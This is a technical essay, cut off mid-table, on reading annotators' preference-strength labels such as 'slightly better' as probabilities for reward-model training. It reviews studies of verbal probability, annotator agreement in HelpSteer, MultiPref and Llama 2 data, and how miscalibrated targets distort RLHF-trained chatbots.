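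In the second half of the grid experiment, which matters more for soft labels, participants saw a grid that was already colored and chose a phrase for it. Across languages, people used more extreme values when they drew a phrase than when they chose a phrase for a drawing. A developer who receives the label "slightly better" wants to know what probability annotators tend to have in mind when they choose it. Most surveys instead ask what number a given word brings to mind, so targets taken from them may be too far from 50%. The size of the difference will also depend on how often each probability comes up, as it did in the two hypothetical datasets with even and clear pairs.

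### Asking for a percentage

A company could avoid translating words into numbers by asking annotators for a number directly, but people round. The answers in the Dutch survey bunched at multiples of ten. Ulmer and colleagues explain that speakers say 50 when they mean 47, and that listeners take round numbers as approximate. A reward model, however, is fitted to the exact number, and near 100%, rounding greatly changes the reward gap that fits best.

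The number 50 is especially ambiguous. Some people say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea, which produces a spike at 50% in many surveys. Wark's scoring created the same ambiguity. Kent thought "possible" could mean anything from 10% to 90%, and Wark's rule for ranges would count that answer as 50%. In preference data, a 50 could come from someone who knows that readers are evenly divided over two poems or from someone who can't judge a chemistry answer. Only the first is useful information about the population share.

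People also tend to be overconfident when they put numbers on their judgments. Jeffrey Friedman, a professor of government at Dartmouth, collected more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty from nearly 1,900 national security officials. ScienceBlog reports that he found an "overwhelming" pattern of overconfidence that was the same for military officers and civilians and for men and women. The officials came from more than 40 NATO and partner countries and were studying at elite military colleges, so there is little reason to expect better from untrained annotators. Overconfidence is usually worst on hard questions and can disappear on easy ones, so a single correction wouldn't work for a dataset that mixes the two.

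Suppose the response an annotator prefers "with 90% confidence" is the better one only 70% of the time. The best gap is 2.20 if the target is 0.90, but 0.85 if the target is the observed frequency of 0.70. Even a perfect dictionary of probability words would not fix this error, because the developer would learn from it what annotators believe, not how often they are right. Annotators also rarely find out whether a second person would have agreed with them, so they have little chance to correct themselves.

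Overconfident numbers can still be informative. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which people forecasting political events could meaningfully distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, more than the three or four strengths on most preference scales. So a company might learn more from percentages than from labels, even if the percentages are overconfident.

### Printing the definition next to the word

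The proposal to tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% has a close parallel in climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines "likely" as a probability above 66% and "very likely" as one above 90%. Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers follow these definitions by showing them sentences from the panel's reports and asking what probability the authors meant. Some readers saw only the sentences, some could also consult a table of definitions, and some saw the numerical range in brackets next to each probability term.

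Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with sentences from American intelligence reports and the official definitions for those reports. Under these definitions, "likely" means 55% to 80%. They added a fourth version that showed the range when the reader moved the mouse over the word. The table shows how often readers' best estimates fell inside the official range.

| Where the definition appeared | Budescu and colleagues, climate reports | Wintle and colleagues, intelligence reports |
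|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 21% | 59% |
| In a separate table | 19% | 64% |
| When the mouse was over the word | Not tested | 65% |
| In brackets next to the word | 30% | 82% |

A separate table barely helped in either experiment, mainly because people rarely looked at it. In another of Budescu's studies, readers opened the table about one time in eight. In the intelligence experiment, 47% of those who had a table opened it at least once, and they did so for an average of two sentences out of eight. A company that explains "slightly better" on page 12 of its guidelines should expect a similar result. Printing "75%" on the button is more likely to work.

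The two experiments produced very different results on how well brackets work, partly because the IPCC's ranges overlap. A probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely", and a reader could reasonably take "likely" to mean 66% to 90%. Readers' beliefs about climate change also affected their answers. In one of Budescu's studies, the average reading of "likely" was 54%, well below the official minimum. The intelligence definitions don't overlap, and the subject is probably less divisive, so 82% seems a fairer guide to what a clear definition can achieve on a neutral topic.

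Even by that figure, 18% of the estimates fell outside a range printed beside the word. The words' ordinary meanings also still influenced readers somewhat. They tended to place "likely" too high, even with "55–80%" in brackets beside it, and "unlikely" too low.

Annotators would have a harder task, because they would have to guess other people's preferences, while these readers could see the answer on the screen. But annotators may use the same buttons thousands of times, and habits can change. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts attached numbers to their probability words from 2004 to 2011. The analysts resisted at first but got used to it, and the unit's head reported that the numbers drew more attention to the judgments.

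A developer can also keep the words and change the numbers assigned to them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) defined the words by how people already used them. In one version of this method, each person gives a best estimate for every phrase, and the boundary between two neighboring phrases is the number that people give equally often for either. Ho and colleagues found that definitions based on usage worked better than the IPCC's. For preference ratings, this would mean asking annotators what share of people they have in mind when they click "slightly better", assuming they have one in mind.

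### From "likely" to "slightly better"

That assumption is the main obstacle to applying this research to preference ratings. "Likely" expresses probability, whereas "slightly better" expresses degree, so most of the evidence applies to ratings only by analogy.

Words of degree may be even harder to translate into numbers. Wark's survey included seven expressions of amount, such as "substantial", "considerable" and "many". For each one, between 27% and 47% of respondents refused to give a numerical meaning, and the rest showed little agreement. The most common answer for "many" was 10 to 1,000. Context would narrow that range, as it would for "much better", but context changes from prompt to prompt.

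The closest experiment dates from around 1990, though the paper went online much later. In *How much more probable is "much more probable"?*, Elsaesser and Henrion (2013) told 19 technical staff at an American research organization that the probability of an event had changed, for instance from 5% to 1%. The staff then chose a phrase for the change, from "a little" to "a great deal" more or less likely. The researchers fitted lines separating the phrases, and these matched 72% of the choices.

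A rater with no preference between two responses is at 50%, so even odds could be the starting point. The table shows what the fitted lines give from there, with Apple's four targets alongside in order of strength.

| Phrase | New probability, starting from 50% | Apple's rating in the same position | Apple's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little more likely | 50% to 58% | Negligibly better | 65% |
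| Somewhat more likely | 58% to 71% | Slightly better | 75% |
| Quite a bit more likely | 71% to 83% | Better | 85% |
| A great deal more likely | Above 83% | Significantly better | 95% |

Apple's first three targets each fall in the range for the next stronger phrase. The comparison is rough because the words differ, but it doesn't support the idea that "slightly" naturally means 75%. In the table of probability phrases compiled by Duan and colleagues, "slightly more than half the time" averages 55%.

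The experiment does support the common assumption that rating scales have symmetric thresholds, like those in the version of ordered logit that did best. Starting from 50%, the boundaries for "less likely" are at about 42%, 31% and 18%, almost a mirror image of those for "more likely". "More" and "less" therefore don't seem to have the asymmetry of "likely" and "unlikely", at least near even odds.

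Elsaesser and Henrion also compared three rules for when people use each phrase, and found that a fixed difference in percentage points fitted better than a fixed ratio of probabilities or of odds. Under that rule, a rise from 50% to 60% gets the same phrase as a rise from 85% to 95%. Equal steps in probability are unequal steps in the reward gap, as with Apple's evenly spaced targets. A developer who gives labels evenly spaced margins therefore shouldn't expect the resulting probabilities to match what people mean by "somewhat" and "quite a bit".

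The sample was small, and its nineteen participants described changes in numbers they had already seen, without having to judge quality. No study of "a little more likely" can establish what probability "slightly better" stands for, because the annotator may not have had one in mind. The more general findings probably do carry over to preference ratings: people can put labels in order, but they disagree about where one label ends and the next begins, and they shift those boundaries when the subject changes.

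### When language models read the words

Developers increasingly get preference labels from language models, which interpret probability words much as people do but with less variety. Belem and colleagues tested ten models and found that seven came closer to the most common human answers than individual people did. Prior knowledge also affected the models' answers much more than people's. When asked how confident a speaker was, the six best models gave answers about 7 points lower if the speaker's statement was false than if it was true.

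In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put numbers on 11 probability words, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people but gave most of them higher numbers. For "possible", the models averaged about 51% and people about 37%. In another test, a model chose a phrase for a number and later converted its own phrase back to a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by an average of 4.5 points. Four models, three of them small ones with downloadable weights, missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

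Petridis and colleagues leave comparisons such as "slightly more probable" to future research, noting that "more likely" could describe a rise from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 90%. A model that labels preferences has to use such comparative words, so its success with "likely" is only indirect evidence about its ratings.

The numbers people attach to words may also not fit the way a model uses them. Duan and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to express doubt in words while answering questions, then used the average number people attach to each phrase to predict which answers were wrong. The predictions were better than chance in seven of eight tests and worse than chance in the other, which tested GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. They improved when the researchers instead based each phrase's number on how often answers containing it were correct.

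## Do stronger ratings go with more agreement, and do they mean the same from everyone?

Apple's training targets imply that 95% of people would choose a response that one annotator called "significantly better", and that 65% would choose one called "negligibly better". Anyone with several independent ratings per pair can check such figures without first deciding what the labels mean. For each "significantly better" rating, they can randomly pick another person who compared the same two responses and record whether that person preferred the same one. The share of matches is the agreement rate for that label. They can do the same for the other labels and compare each rate with its target.

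If the rates match the targets rather than just rising at each step, the developer can use the targets as probabilities, at least on that dataset. The match may not hold on other datasets, because the rates depend on the mix of pairs as well as the wording of the ratings. About 1,500 ratings at one level would be enough to estimate a rate near 80% to within 2 points. The public MultiPref dataset has four ratings for each of its 10,461 comparisons.

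Nobody appears to have published this table for annotators' original ratings. The closest results use filtered ratings or replace the second person with a reward model.

### A test that dice would pass

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) came closest to the direct test. Using the individual ratings that NVIDIA released for HelpSteer3, they hid one annotator's rating and kept the case only if all the other annotators preferred the same response. They then checked whether the hidden rating favoured that response too. The last column of the table shows the result of the same test on random ratings.

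| Average strength of the other ratings | Hidden ratings checked | Hidden rating agrees | Random ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% | 90% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% | 100% |

Perfect agreement between people is suspicious, and NVIDIA's filter explains it. The ratings run from −3 to 3 with no zero, and NVIDIA releases a pair only if its three closest ratings lie within two points of each other. Two people who prefer different responses can meet that limit only if both rate their favourite "slightly better" (−1 and 1). If two annotators said "better" and a third disagreed, NVIDIA left the pair out of the dataset. Each of the 118 dissenting ratings in the first row must therefore be one "slightly better" against two "slightly better" ratings for the other response.

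The random column shows what would happen if three annotators ignored the responses and each rolled a die to pick one of the six ratings. NVIDIA's rule keeps 60 of the 216 possible outcomes, and among those 60, agreement rises with strength, as it does in the real data. Khorasani and colleagues warn that their result doesn't establish calibration, and that the 100% figures apply only where the remaining annotators agree.

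The agreement statistics that NVIDIA publishes have the same weakness. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared distance between two people's ratings of the same pair, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the value expected if their ratings were unrelated. Squaring makes a disagreement three times as wide count nine times as much.

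| Ratings included | Kappa, HelpSteer2 | Kappa, three people rolling dice |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.489 | 0 |
| Closest three, if they span two points or less | 0.843 | 0.83 |
| The same, without pairs that average zero | 0.878 | 0.86 |

The first step removes outlying ratings and drops the 10% of pairs whose closest three ratings still span more than two points. The next step drops the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rating rounds to zero. Together, the two steps remove about 30% of the pairs.

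NVIDIA's annotators were clearly not rating at random, because their raw kappa of 0.489 is far above zero. But the filter alone could produce a value close to 0.878. (The figures for random ratings use the distances between NVIDIA's codes. If −1 and 1 count as neighbouring steps, they fall to about 0.77, which is still high for random ratings.) Pairs rated by more people also pass the filter more easily. Among any five ratings, at least three favour the same response, and ratings on one side are never more than two points apart, so a pair with five ratings always passes.

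For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues report a kappa between 0.857 and 0.897 for each part of the dataset. They credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering. Recruitment and quality control may well have helped, but we can't tell how much without the kappa from before filtering.

This filtering rules out a calibration test on the final data, because it keeps only pairs where all three ratings favour the same response. The measured agreement rate is therefore 100% for both "slightly better" and "much better".

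### Disagreement before filtering

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used every individual annotation from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those that NVIDIA's filter removes. MultiPref's annotators could call a pair a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. For HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred preferences from the helpfulness scores, counting a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

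In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses.

These last figures aren't strong evidence against a 95% target. Suppose 95% of people prefer A, and everyone on either side feels strongly. A group of four annotators will then include significant preferences on both sides 18.5% of the time, because any of the four might dissent. The observed 11% could therefore occur with a high agreement rate or a low one, depending on how often annotators used the strong label. Zhang and colleagues also chart how often each combination of ratings occurs. The chart contains the data needed for the direct test, but they use it to study disagreement and don't report an agreement rate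 for each label.

They also read samples of contested pairs to find out why people disagreed. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and unclear prompts were a factor in about a fifth of each. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. If most disagreement comes from taste, as seems likely from these numbers, training annotators better wouldn't remove it, and one reader's strong rating is a poor guide to what the next reader will say.

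Apple reported in 2025 that its graders' preferences differed on about 20% to 30% of a random sample, usually where the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. Apple doesn't break this down by strength, but the overall rate allows a rough check of its four targets from 2024. If each label's target equals its agreement rate, the average target across the dataset must equal the overall agreement rate, here 70% to 80%. The four targets average 80% if graders use the four levels equally often. That is at the top of the range, so the targets would be too high on average if graders favoured the stronger labels. The check assumes that "differ" means choosing opposite responses, and that the 2025 data resemble the 2024 data.

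*ResponseRank* also tested whether stated strength can stand in for agreement, by training on MultiPref with preferences ranked by strength in two ways. Ranking them by the annotator's own label, slight or clear, raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.6 percentage points over ordinary training, which could be chance, compared with 3.0 points when they were ranked by how far the four annotators agreed.

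If strong labels reliably marked the pairs people agree on, the two gains should be closer. But the comparison is uneven, because agreement draws on four people's judgments and a stated strength on only one. The method could also learn from stated strength only when the same annotator had used both labels.

### Llama 2's accuracy at each level

In 2023, Meta published the best-known agreement figures by rating level. They show how often reward models agreed with the annotators' choices, the same measure Meta used in its experiment with margins. This time, Meta tested a safety model and a helpfulness model, each on safety and helpfulness data.

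| Rating | Safety data: safety model | Safety data: helpfulness model | Helpfulness data: helpfulness model | Helpfulness data: safety model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Better | 76.3% | 73.2% | 67.5% | 57.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 63.8% | 60.9% | 53.8% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 55.3% | 54.5% | 54.7% | 52.2% |

Accuracy falls with every step down the scale in all four columns, which is good evidence that the labels are in the right order. Meta also says that human annotators agree more when the responses are more distinct, but gives no numbers.

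Accuracy for the top label differs a lot by domain. When each model is tested on the kind of data it was trained for, its accuracy on pairs labeled "significantly better" is 94.3% for safety and 80.7% for helpfulness, while accuracy for the weakest label is close to 55% on both. One reason may be that "significantly better" on a safety question often means that one response broke a rule and the other didn't, which is easier to recognize than a large difference in helpfulness. In 18% of the safety data, the chosen response was safe and the other was not. The safety model got 94.3% of those pairs right, compared with 57% when both responses were safe and 60% when both were unsafe.

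The accuracies in the table depend on the model as well as the human labels, so they aren't agreement rates, and neither 94.3% nor 80.7% should replace Apple's 95%. In the last two columns, Meta used different models on the same pairs and human labels, and the accuracy for "significantly better" was 80.7% with one model and 64.6% with the other.

A simple calculation separates the model's errors from human disagreement. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the more popular response in each pair, and the model picks that response with probability $q$. The model then matches a random person's label with probability

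$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

whereas a second person matches it with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. An accuracy of 80.7% could come from a flawless model ($q = 1$) and people who split 80.7 to 19.3, in which case a second person would agree only 69% of the time. It could equally come from people who agree completely and a model that errs on 19.3% of pairs. Accuracy can therefore be higher or lower than the agreement rate, and the size of the difference is unknown.

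Model error also distorts the comparison between levels. A reward model probably makes more mistakes when responses are similar, so its accuracy could be lower on pairs rated "slightly better" than on pairs rated "significantly better", even if people agreed equally often on both. For example, a model might miss the wrong letter in the misspelled poem.

### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether a rating predicts the annotator's own later choice. Participants compared two answers to each question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

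| First rating | Comparisons repeated | Same response preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |

People repeated their stronger judgments more often, as expected, but both rates are low. They failed to repeat about a quarter of their "much better" judgments within three days. Some of the failures will be answers of "about the same" the second time, which the study counts as a change, so 58.6% is further above guessing than it looks. The sample is also too small to establish that stronger judgments are repeated more often, because the difference between the two rates is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 22.

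Even so, these rates make a 95% target hard to defend for such pairs. People usually agree with their own earlier choices more often than with a stranger's, so agreement between people would probably be even lower. The researchers therefore left slight preferences out of the data they used to train and test their reward model.

### The same label from different annotators

An agreement rate for "much better" averages over everyone who used the label. It could be 80% because each annotator's strong ratings are right 80% of the time, or because half the annotators reach 95% and the other half 65%. In the second case, 80% would be the wrong probability for every rating.

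In OpenAI's summarization project, each labeler answered 10% to 20% of their questions from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare people on the same summaries. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. This range helps explain why the researchers' confidence cut-off for 80% agreement differed from labeler to labeler. A labeler who agrees with them 85% of the time overall needs no cut-off, while one who agrees 65% of the time may reach 80% only at the top few points of the nine-point scale.

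OpenAI used these cut-offs to select reliable labels for choosing between reward models. When it also applied them to the training data, the reward models became less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. So a weak rating does carry some information about which response is better, and developers who discard slight preferences lose that information.

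Few datasets have enough ratings per annotator to run the direct test separately for each one. According to Zhang and colleagues, about 1,000 people worked on HelpSteer2 and rated an average of 75 pairs each. If those ratings were spread evenly over three strengths, each person would have 25 at each level. An agreement rate of 80% measured on 25 ratings has a margin of error of 16 points. MultiPref's annotators rated about 225 pairs each, which makes the margins narrower but still wide.

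Part of the variation between people is response style, a habit of using a scale in a certain way whatever the question. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) measured it among annotators who judged aesthetic quality, once with scores from 1 to 5 and once by comparing items in pairs. One annotator gave extreme scores (1 or 5) 10% of the time, and another 81%. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65.

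An annotator's tendency to score everything high or low cancels out when two responses are compared, but a tendency to use extreme scores does not. Suppose two annotators rate the same good response and the same mediocre one. One scores them 4 and 3, and the other scores them 5 and 1. HelpSteer3's guidelines tie the preference to the difference in scores, so the first annotator should choose "slightly better" or "better" and the second "much better", even though they may see the same gap in quality.

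Annotators' rankings came closer to the group's when they compared items directly than when they scored them, but annotators still varied in how often they called ties. Some never did, while one did in 25.7% of comparisons, and those who called more ties tended to agree less with the consensus. Someone who calls ties often presumably counts a wider range of differences as "about the same", so their "slightly better" would stand for a larger difference than other people's.

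### Experts, crowdworkers and vendors

Whole groups of annotators may also differ. MultiPref has four ratings for each comparison, two from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. In 9.2% of them, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite responses. The two experts also gave different labels to the same comparison 50.1% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as a difference.

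The 9.2% may show, as Jha believes, that it matters whom a company hires, but chance could produce the same number. Suppose all four annotators come from a single population in which 82% of people prefer the same response in any pair. If they are split into two groups of two, and ties are ignored, the groups will choose opposite responses in about 9% of the cases where both groups are unanimous. A better test would regroup the same four people so that each group has one expert and one crowdworker, and see whether opposite verdicts become rarer.

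Despite the reversals, the six chatbots in the dataset also ranked in the same order with either group's labels. The difference may not matter to a developer who only wants to know which chatbot is best, but one who turns individual ratings into training targets can't rely on such errors cancelling for each pair.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data suggest that ratings differ between vendors, the companies that recruit and manage annotators. In most of the dataset, ratings cluster around "better" for one response or the other, but in the multilingual part, which came from a different vendor, they cluster around zero.

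| Data | Vendor | Main source of prompts | Where ratings cluster | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general | Scale AI | WildChat | "Better", either way | 2.04 |
| HelpSteer3, science and mathematics | Scale AI | WildChat | "Better", either way | 2.06 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | "Better", either way | 1.92 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near zero | 1.70 |
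| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near zero | 1.72 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger judgments. Another explanation they offer is that the ShareGPT prompts may be easier, because users wrote them for earlier, weaker chatbots, and easy prompts leave less room for one response to beat another.

Neither explanation alone fits all five rows. Scale AI also supplied the ratings for HelpSteer2, which cluster near zero. The coding prompts also come from ShareGPT, yet their ratings cluster at "better". Coding may be a special case, since code often either works or fails. The two datasets also differ in their guidelines and in which chatbots wrote the responses. Until someone sends the same pairs to both companies, a developer who combines their data can't tell whether "better" means the same thing from both.

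### When scores and comparisons conflict

HelpSteer2's preferences usually fit the helpfulness scores that the same people gave. But 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores still had what Wang and colleagues call a consistent preference, and 7.4% of the pairs showed no preference although their scores differed by at least a point.

An annotator can consistently prefer one of two responses they scored equally. On a five-point scale, an annotator who thinks one response deserves 3.4 and another 2.6 has to give both a 3. Wang and colleagues take the 45.5% as evidence that a comparison can distinguish responses that receive the same score.

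The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because NVIDIA didn't let annotators call a tie. Suppose annotators see no difference and pick a side at random, always rating it "slightly better". Three annotators would all pick the same side 25% of the time. With four, keeping the three closest ratings gives a unanimous result 62.5% of the time, and with five it always does. Since each pair had three to five annotators, guessing could account for a "consistent" preference in nearly half of the equally scored pairs.

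Some slight preferences may be arbitrary, because slight preferences favoured the second response more than stronger ones did. Annotators rated the second response "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, a ratio of 1.25. For the two stronger labels combined, the ratio was only 1.06. Better chatbots may have supplied the second response more often, as Wang and colleagues note, but a real advantage in quality should also show up in the stronger ratings. A habit of favouring the last response read would matter most when the responses seem equal.

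Direct comparisons still look more dependable than differences between scores. On HelpSteer2's unfiltered data, agreement (kappa) was 0.489 for stated preferences, while Zhang and colleagues found 0.389 for preferences derived from the scores. This comparison is rough because the two calculations use different numbers of categories. But in early experiments, NVIDIA found that preferences derived from scores made comparatively poor training data for Bradley–Terry reward models.

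## What a wrong reading does to the reward model and the trained system

If a developer treats "slightly better" as a 75% chance of agreement in training when only 60% of people would agree, the best-fitting reward gap is 1.10 instead of 0.41. How much harm this does depends on what the developer uses the reward model for.

### When only the order matters

One way to improve a chatbot's answers is to generate, say, 16 responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. Doubling every gap between rewards leaves the same response on top, so exaggerated gaps do no harm here.

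The wrong percentages can still change which response the reward model scores higher if the two sides of a disagreement use different labels. Suppose 60% of people call A "slightly better" and 40% call B "significantly better". With Apple's targets of 0.75 and 0.95, the average target for A is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.47. The reward model then learns to score B higher, although most people prefer A. If both sides use the same label, the majority's favourite still scores higher with any target above 0.5.

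The size of a reward gap matters when the reward must be weighed against something else. *ResponseRank* gives the example of choosing between a risky action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and a safe one that is always mediocre. Ranking the three outcomes doesn't settle which action is better. In chatbot training, developers weigh a reward gap against a penalty for changing the chatbot and the gaps on other prompts.

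### From a reward gap to a chatbot's answers

Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot, which researchers call the policy, to raise the average reward of its responses. Developers usually subtract a penalty so that the policy doesn't drift into strange text that happens to score well. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* states the standard solution to this problem, from which the policy's odds of giving A rather than B follow:

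$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\Delta$ is the reward gap. If the gap comes from a target $z$, the last factor equals $(z/(1-z))^{1/\beta}$. With β = 0.5, this is the square of the target's odds, so a target of 0.60 multiplies the policy's odds by 1.5², or 2.25, and a target of 0.75 multiplies them by 3², or 9. The table also shows how often the policy would give A if the starting model gave both responses equally often.

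| Penalty weight β | Odds multiplied by, target 0.60 | Odds multiplied by, target 0.75 | Policy gives A, target 0.60 | Policy gives A, target 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 9 | 69% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 59,049 | 98.3% | 99.998% |

At β = 0.5, the wrong target moves the policy almost five times as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence (0.37 instead of 0.08). We can score each policy on the developer's own objective, reward minus KL penalty, using rewards with the true gap (0.41 for A and 0 for B). The correctly trained policy scores 0.24, the starting model 0.20 and the policy trained on the wrong target 0.18, so on this pair training on the wrong target is worse than not training.

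A developer can correct a uniform error by changing β, which most developers already tune by trial and error. If every gap is 2.7 times too large, raising β from 0.5 to 1.35 restores the right policy. But the error is unlikely to be the same for every label. Suppose 95% is the correct share for "significantly better". The odds for those pairs should then rise by a factor of 361 at β = 0.5, but at β = 1.35 they rise by a factor of only about 9.

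Some developers use hardly any penalty. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic used a weight of 0.001 and suggested that the penalty might be unnecessary. A policy trained to the optimum with so small a penalty would give the highest-scoring response almost every time, so only the order of the scores would matter. But training stops long before that point, so the sizes of the gaps between scores still affect which behaviours change first and how quickly.

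Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses a policy is likely to produce. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. For two equally likely responses, the variance is 0.04 with the correct score gap of 0.41 and 0.30 with the exaggerated gap of 1.10, so the bound is about twice as high for the correct gap. Exaggerated labels on close pairs could therefore speed up training but also push the policy too far.

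### One chatbot, many prompts

The reward gap on one prompt also affects the answers to others, because the same network answers all of them. Suppose a chatbot can learn to give long or short answers but can't easily learn a different length for each topic. On medical prompts, 60% of people prefer the long answer, while on coding prompts, 70% prefer the short one. The correct reward gaps are 0.41 in favour of long medical answers and 0.85 in favour of short coding answers, so with equal numbers of prompts, short answers earn more reward overall.

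If the developer reads the medical labels as 75%, the medical gap rises to 1.10 and long answers get more reward. The chatbot then becomes long-winded about code as well. In both cases, the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Differences between annotators mostly average out when each person rates a random mix of prompts, but rating habits tied to a topic or language do not. A reward model can detect the language of a response, so if one group of annotators rates all the responses in that language, the model learns the group's habits as if they were properties of the responses.

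Suppose 70% of people prefer the better response in every English and Japanese pair. One vendor's annotators favour strong labels, which average 0.80 on these pairs. Another vendor's annotators are more cautious, and their labels average 0.60. The table shows the effect on the policy's odds at β = 0.5.

| How the developer divides the work | English: average label | English: odds multiplied by | Japanese: average label | Japanese: odds multiplied by |
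|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vendor rates half of each language | 0.70 | 5.4 | 0.70 | 5.4 |
| First vendor rates English, second rates Japanese | 0.80 | 16 | 0.60 | 2.25 |

With the second arrangement, the chatbot changes too much in English and too little in Japanese. Buying more ratings from the same vendors would only make the wrong averages more precise. HelpSteer3 has a similar structure. One company supplied its multilingual ratings, which cluster near zero, but not the rest. NVIDIA's scaled loss gives milder ratings less weight, so if the multilingual annotators were simply more cautious, their languages would have less influence on the reward model.

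Even random errors may not cancel completely, because training averages the labels rather than the gaps. Suppose the true share is 90%, which corresponds to a gap of 2.20, and annotators are equally likely to report a label that fits a gap 1 higher or 1 lower. Their labels are 0.96 and 0.77, which average 0.86, so the reward model learns a gap of 1.85 instead of 2.20.

*CHARM* (2025) reports that existing reward models systematically score some chatbots' responses higher than human votes justify. The researchers corrected this with ratings from Chatbot Arena. Although they used only two chatbots for the correction, the scores for other chatbots also moved closer to human preferences, which suggests that the error came from features many chatbots share. Strength ratings may not be the cause, but annotators who used "much better" more freely for a particular style would produce the same pattern.

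The same reward gap can also mean different things on different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) tested a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data by scoring 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and comparing the scores with the responses' ranks. The same increase in reward could move a response up a few places on one prompt and many places on another. *InfAlign* calls this miscalibration, but a reward model with perfect preference probabilities could show the same variation. When most responses to a prompt are about equally good, their scores should be close together even though their ranks are spread out.

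### Noisy labels and contested pairs

Three studies from 2023 and 2024, on noisy labels, annotator agreement and soft labels, also tested training methods that use preference strength or agreement. None of the three used annotators' own strength ratings, so they are better evidence about the methods than about how to read the ratings.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic data in different orders and estimated the strength of each preference as the average reward gap across the ten. For about a quarter of the pairs, this average was negative, meaning that the models on average gave a higher reward to the response the annotator had rejected. GPT-4's labels matched the original labels for 96% of the 500 strongest validation pairs, 54% of those with strengths near zero and 16% of the 500 weakest.

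The researchers then used these strengths as margins, either alone or together with reversing or softening the labels they suspected were wrong. Margins improved accuracy at first, but reward models trained with margins alone eventually overfitted to the noisy labels, as ordinary ones did. The benefit of changing suspect labels was clearer when the researchers trained chatbots without a KL penalty. Late in training, chatbots trained with the ordinary or margin-only reward model drifted rapidly and erratically from their starting point, while those trained with reward models that used reversed or softened labels drifted at a steady rate.

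A developer might conclude that they should drop contested pairs from the training data. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this idea with OpenAI's summarization data, in which some pairs have many votes. For example, 22 people split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip, while all 22 agreed on another pair. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels, and one chosen at random.

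The set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set produced the least accurate. For three of the models, the table shows the rank correlation between the model's scores and expert judgments of news summaries.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Relevance | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
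| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
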